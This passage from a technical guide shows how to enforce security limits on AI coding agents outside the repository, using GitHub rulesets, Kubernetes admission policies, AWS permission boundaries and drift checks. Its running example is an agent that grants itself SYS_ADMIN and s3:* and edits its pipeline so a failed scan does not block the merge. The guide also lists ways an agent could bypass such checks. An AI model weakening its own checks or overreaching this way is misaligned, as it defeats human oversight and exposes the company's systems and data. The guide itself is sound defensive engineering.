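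A correct model has to test the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111, and count the policy as allowing the request if either test passes. The policy names the account and not Ace, but the account has permission and passes it on to Ace. If the model evaluated both policies only for Ace and required each to allow the request, the bucket's policy wouldn't match. The result would wrongly show AWS still refusing the request, and the model would report no new access.

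Barnett and colleagues built such a model on top of Zelkova. They generated about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the model gave the same result as AWS's real authorisation code on all of them. The tests also exposed two cases that AWS's documentation described incompletely. The extra precision adds little time. On a million requests, the median response took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349.

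One team at Amazon uses the model to check proposed edits to organisation-wide limits before applying them. The tool checks for new access that nobody should have and for permissions that applications need but would lose. When the paper appeared, the service was internal, and AWS was still building versions for customers. The documented custom checks take one old policy and one new one.

Even a complete model of IAM would cover only part of the thumbnail pull request. A container with `SYS_ADMIN` and no seccomp filter may be able to take over its node, and an intruder who controls the node can often use the node's cloud role. Comparing capabilities would show `SYS_ADMIN`, and comparing the service's IAM policy would show `s3:*`, but neither would show the node's role, because that role's policy has not changed. To find that route, a tool would need to model how the container's settings, the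 node and the cloud account are connected. Until a team has such a model, the reviewer has to consider the flagged differences together.

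## Limits enforced outside the repository

The added-access check normally runs as a step in a pipeline, and the thumbnail agent edited its pipeline. A check is not independent if the author of the change can edit it. Some limits therefore have to be enforced where the agent has no write access, such as in the organisation's settings, the cluster or the cloud account.

A team can test whether a limit counts as enforced outside the repository by listing every credential that can change it, including the pipeline's own. An agent that can't log in to AWS can still write Terraform that a deployment role with broad permissions applies after the merge.

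### Before the merge

An administrator of a GitHub organisation can require pull requests to pass a workflow from another repository. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the administrator selects the source repository and the workflow in the organisation's settings. Suppose the thumbnail company keeps a scan in a repository called `policy`, which only the security team can change. The agent's `continue-on-error: true` stops a failed scan in the thumbnail repository from blocking the merge, but the scan from `policy` still finds `Unconfined` and blocks it. GitHub ignores any branch or path filters in a required workflow, so the `policy` scan runs on every pull request to the protected branch.

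According to GitHub (2023), the administrator can take the workflow from a branch, a tag or a fixed commit. With a branch, a new rule and any mistakes in it reach every repository as soon as the security team merges the rule. A fixed commit prevents unexpected changes, but somebody has to update it. An "evaluate" mode lets the company try a rule before it blocks anyone.

The central scan still reads files that the agent wrote. If it applies suppression comments or a baseline file from the thumbnail repository, the agent can hide findings without editing `policy`. The workflow should therefore use its own scanner settings and not run scripts from the pull request.

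On GitHub, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check, so an agent's token may be able to mark a failed scan as passed. An administrator can prevent this by requiring the result to come from one named app. Naming GitHub Actions as that app helps little, because a workflow the agent has edited also reports through it. For tools that report to GitHub's code scanning, a separate rule blocks the merge if the required tool is missing, so the agent can't get around the scan by deleting the scanner.

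GitHub can also reject a pipeline edit before it becomes a pull request. *About rulesets* describes push rules that reject any commit that changes specified paths. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example that protects `.github/workflows/*` and lets one repository role bypass the rule. Rejecting the push gives stronger protection than requiring a code owner's approval, because an edited workflow can run on a branch before anyone approves it. Push rules are available only for private and internal repositories on GitHub's enterprise plan.

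On other GitHub plans, a narrower token can provide much the same protection. GitHub requires a separate permission to change workflow files, so a token that can push code but lacks this permission cannot change them. It can still change the Terraform folder and any script that a workflow calls. An agent running on a programmer's laptop may also use the programmer's own credentials, which a restricted token elsewhere does not limit.

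### When the cluster receives the manifest

Admission control is a check that a cluster makes when someone submits a workload. The cluster's API server identifies the sender, confirms that the sender may create such an object, and runs the admission checks before storing it. These checks apply however the manifest arrived, so they also cover an agent or engineer who skips the repository and sends it directly to the API server.

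The simplest check is built in. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes how a label on a namespace selects one of the Pod Security Standards and a mode. In `enforce` mode the cluster rejects Pods that violate the level, in `warn` mode it warns the sender, and in `audit` mode it adds a note to the audit log. A namespace can enforce Baseline and warn about Restricted at the same time. If the thumbnail namespace enforces Baseline, the refusal of the agent's Pod reads roughly like this:

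```
violates PodSecurity "baseline:latest":
  non-default capabilities (container "thumbnails" must not
    include "SYS_ADMIN" in securityContext.capabilities.add),
  seccompProfile (container "thumbnails" must not set
    securityContext.seccompProfile.type to "Unconfined")
```

This refusal can be easy to miss because teams usually submit a Deployment, from which Kubernetes creates the Pods, and `enforce` applies only to the Pods. *Set permissions*, a guide for GOV.UK developers, shows a warning that lists four violations, followed by the line "deployment.apps/nginx created". A pipeline that checks only whether the cluster accepted the Deployment would report success, even though no new Pod can start. With Kubernetes's usual gradual update, the old Pods keep serving users. The pipeline has to wait for the new Pods and fail if they don't appear.

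The namespace label also needs protection. If the team keeps the namespace's manifest in the thumbnail repository, an agent can change the label from `baseline` to `privileged`, and the next deployment will switch off the check. The identity that deploys the service should not have permission to edit namespaces.

The narrower profiler manifest needs an exemption from Baseline, because Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* don't allow a container to add `PERFMON` at that level. Pod Security Admission allows exemptions by user, namespace or runtime class, but not for a single capability. Exempting the thumbnail namespace to admit `PERFMON` would therefore also admit `SYS_ADMIN`, `Unconfined` and privileged mode.

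Exempting a user can also exempt more people than intended. The Pods for every Deployment are created by a controller, a program in the cluster, so exempting the controller's account exempts everyone who is allowed to create a Deployment.

### Writing a rule for one service

A company can write its own admission rules in a short expression language called CEL. This one limits which capabilities a Deployment's containers may add:

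```yaml
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - apiGroups: ["apps"]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
    resources: ["deployments"]
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
      c.?securityContext.?capabilities.?add.orValue([])
        .all(x, x == "PERFMON"))
  message: "This service may add only PERFMON"
```

The expression requires every capability added in the containers to be `PERFMON`, and a container that adds none passes. The agent's manifest adds `SYS_ADMIN`, so the cluster rejects the Deployment itself and the deployment command fails immediately. The narrower manifest passes. If the company has exempted the namespace from Baseline, it needs similar expressions for the rest of Baseline's restrictions. It also needs a version that matches Pods directly, because other kinds of object can create Pods too.

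Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that such a rule has no effect until a second object, called a binding, applies it to some part of the cluster. The binding also specifies whether to deny a request that breaks the rule, warn the sender or record the violation. Changing `Deny` to `Audit` in the binding therefore means that violations are logged but no longer blocked.

CEL handles missing fields more safely than the first Rego rule for seccomp, which accepted a manifest without the field. In CEL, reading a missing field without the question marks causes an error, and by default the cluster refuses the request when a rule errors.

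An expression can also read the existing object, so the cluster can run its own small check for added access, such as refusing any update that adds a capability. This works only for updates, because if someone deletes the Deployment and creates it again, the cluster has no old version to compare against.

### Audit mode, exemptions and outages

Gatekeeper and Kyverno are separate programs that provide admission rules. The API server sends them each relevant request and waits for a response. Gatekeeper is built on Open Policy Agent, so its rules can be written in Rego. Kyverno comes with many ready-made rules, including *Restrict seccomp strict*, which disallows both `Unconfined` and a missing profile. The published version has its failure action set to `Audit`, so a team that installs it unchanged will get reports about the thumbnail manifest, but the manifest will still run.

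Running a rule in audit mode before enforcing it shows what the rule would break. Kubernetes also has a dry run that lists existing Pods violating a stricter level. In the sample output from Kubernetes, the cluster's own system Pods violate both Baseline and Restricted, which is why system namespaces usually need exemptions. Pod Security Admission checks Pods when they are created, so enforcing a level doesn't affect running Pods. A Pod that violates the level may fail weeks later, when its node restarts and the cluster tries to replace it.

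Exemptions can remain in force after they are no longer needed. Gatekeeper skips admission checks in a namespace with a particular label, although its audit still lists violations there. Google's Policy Controller uses the same label, and according to Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller*, removing a namespace from the list of exemptions does not remove the label. The namespace can therefore stay exempt until somebody deletes the label by hand.

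If Gatekeeper stops responding, the cluster by default lets requests through unchecked. According to *Failing Closed* in its documentation, Gatekeeper then relies on the audit to find whatever got in meanwhile, so the agent's container could run until someone reads the report. The alternative setting refuses requests during an outage, so a broken policy service can stop urgent repairs. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* describes this choice as a direct trade-off between availability and enforcement. Rules in CEL avoid most of the problem because they run inside the API server rather than in a separate service.

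Anyone with enough permission in the cluster can delete these rules. Rules created through the API can't block changes to themselves, because a faulty one could then block its own repair (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes 1.36 added an experimental way to load rules from files on the API server's disk before it accepts any requests. Nobody can delete those rules through the API, and they can block the deletion of other rules. The feature reached beta in version 1.37 in August (Kubernetes, 2026).

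A cluster with several API servers needs the same files on each, since Kubernetes doesn't synchronise them. Customers of managed clusters usually can't access the API servers' disks. If whoever manages the files also keeps them in a repository, the agent must not have write access to it.

### Caps on cloud permissions

AWS has two controls that limit what an IAM policy can grant. A permissions boundary is a policy that sets the maximum permissions a user or role can receive from its own policies. A service control policy does the same for the accounts in an organisation, except the management account. Neither grants any access. A role can make only the requests that its own policies, its boundary and the organisation's service control policies all allow.

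Suppose the security team gives the thumbnail role this boundary:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::thumbs/*"
}
```

The agent's statement, `s3:*` on every resource, then has much less effect.

| Request | Agent's policy | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write `thumbs/profiles/run1` | allows | allows | allowed |
| Read `thumbs/profiles/run1` | allows | allows | allowed |
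| Delete `thumbs/images/cat.jpg` | allows | does not allow | refused |
| Read `billing-archive/2025.csv` | allows | does not allow | refused |
| Change the bucket policy of `thumbs` | allows | does not allow | refused |

The endpoint works, and the company's other data is out of reach. Only the access in the second row is excessive, because the service never needs to read saved profiles. A bucket policy can sometimes grant access beyond a boundary, for instance by naming a user directly. An explicit Deny in the boundary prevents this.

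If Terraform creates the role, however, the permissions boundary may be a single line in the agent's own repository. The team can keep the line there and have AWS enforce it. The deployment role's policy can include a condition that lets the role create roles, or change their permissions, only when the approved boundary is attached. The deployment role should also lack permission to remove a boundary or edit the boundary's policy. If the agent deletes the line, AWS rejects the deployment. The deployment role's own policy must be kept where neither the agent nor this pipeline can change it.

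An organisation-wide deny suits actions that almost nobody needs. The company could forbid everyone except a storage administration role from changing bucket policies, which would stop an intruder from sharing a bucket with an outside account. But it can't deny `s3:GetObject` to everyone, because many services have to read files. Without the boundary, the thumbnail service could still read the billing archive.

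### The agent's own settings

A coding agent's own configuration sets which commands it may run without asking, whether it works in a sandbox, and which outside tools it can use. Teams often keep these files in the repository so that everyone gets the same settings. AWS recommends this for its agent, Kiro, and advises teams to review the file that connects an agent to tools as they would an IAM policy. One entry to avoid in Kiro is `autoApprove: ["*"]`, which removes the approval prompt from every tool call.

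*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) looked for risky entries of this kind in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. There were 2,660 assembled setups with at least two kinds of agent component, and the other 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. The scans date from September 2026. A second program repeated the checks, a language model judged the unclear cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

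| Finding | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Skill that preapproves broad tool use | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Settings that permit broad command execution | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | |

A tool server is a program that gives the agent access to something outside it, such as a database. If the settings don't specify a version, the same settings file can start different code after an update. Broad permissions include entries such as `Bash(python:*)`, which approves any Python program, including one that edits files or sends data over the network.

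These rates are for public repositories that advertise or share agent tooling, and Kapner and colleagues warn against applying them more widely. They also measured what the files declare but didn't test what an agent could do as a result. A company may have approved a broad permission on purpose, or may run the agent in a sandbox that limits it. The scan could also have missed problems, and the researchers didn't measure how many.

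Judging these settings requires knowing how each agent interprets them. The scanner first flagged broad approvals of `find`, a file search command that can run other commands. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve `find` when it's used to run other commands, so the researchers removed 62 findings. Their second program had made the same mistake.

Coding agents have sometimes been able to write to the files that restrict them. Limits that matter should therefore come from outside the project, such as from settings an administrator installs on the machine or a sandbox the operating system enforces. Some agent developers have moved in this direction. Since version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, for example, a project's own settings can no longer turn on `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips approval prompts.

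Written instructions to an agent are a weaker limit. AWS recommends them but says they don't guarantee secure output. Jha, Anand and colleagues list enforceable limits on agents' authority among the field's open research problems.

### What central limits cost

A central rule needs an exception for each legitimate use it forbids. The thumbnail profiler needs one for `PERFMON`, and a storage driver needs one for privileged mode. If nobody removes old exceptions, an agent may eventually work in a namespace where few rules still apply. An exception should name one service and one setting, and have an owner and an end date. AWS requires documented approval for exceptions to its scan thresholds, and warns that teams find ways around gates that cause too much friction.

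Central rules also fall behind what teams use, and the effect depends on whether the rules list permitted or forbidden actions. A boundary that lists permitted actions blocks a new AWS feature until the security team adds it, delaying the people who need it, while a rule that lists forbidden actions allows the feature until someone notices that it is dangerous. Listing permitted actions is safer for a service with a narrow job, such as making thumbnails. Across a whole organisation, it would generate so many requests that listing forbidden actions is usually the only practical option.

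Like a company-wide reference policy, a cap that fits hundreds of services can't block a small increase in one service's access. Even the thumbnail boundary allows reading saved profiles, which the added-access check would flag. Central limits are useful mainly for the few actions that would be hardest to undo, such as sharing data outside the company or taking over a node.

### Comparing what is deployed with the repository

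All of these measures can miss changes made directly in the cloud account or the cluster. An engineer may grant `s3:*` in the web console during an outage and forget to remove it, or an agent may make the same grant with credentials it has found. The resulting difference between the live configuration and the repository is called drift.

A team can check for drift by running `terraform plan` every night on the unchanged main branch. The plan should be empty. If it would replace `s3:*` with the original two actions, someone has changed the policy outside the repository. The nightly job needs only read access, and its definition should be kept outside the repositories it checks. Tools such as Argo CD and Flux continuously run a similar check for Kubernetes manifests.

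The comparison does not detect changes that went through a pull request. After someone merges the thumbnail agent's edits and deploys them, the repository and the account both contain `s3:*`, so there is no drift. Terraform also compares only the resources it manages. If an engineer attaches a second policy to the thumbnail role under a new name, the plan can stay empty while the role gains access. To find that policy, the team needs to list everything in the account and check the list against its repositories.

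Many of these tools can restore the repository's version automatically, but doing so isn't always safe. During an attack, an engineer might manually remove the thumbnail service's write permission, and an automatic repair would give it back to the intruder. The added-access check can distinguish added access from removed access if it treats the repository's version as the old one and the deployed version as the new one. The tool can then revert added access automatically and ask a person before restoring access that someone has removed.
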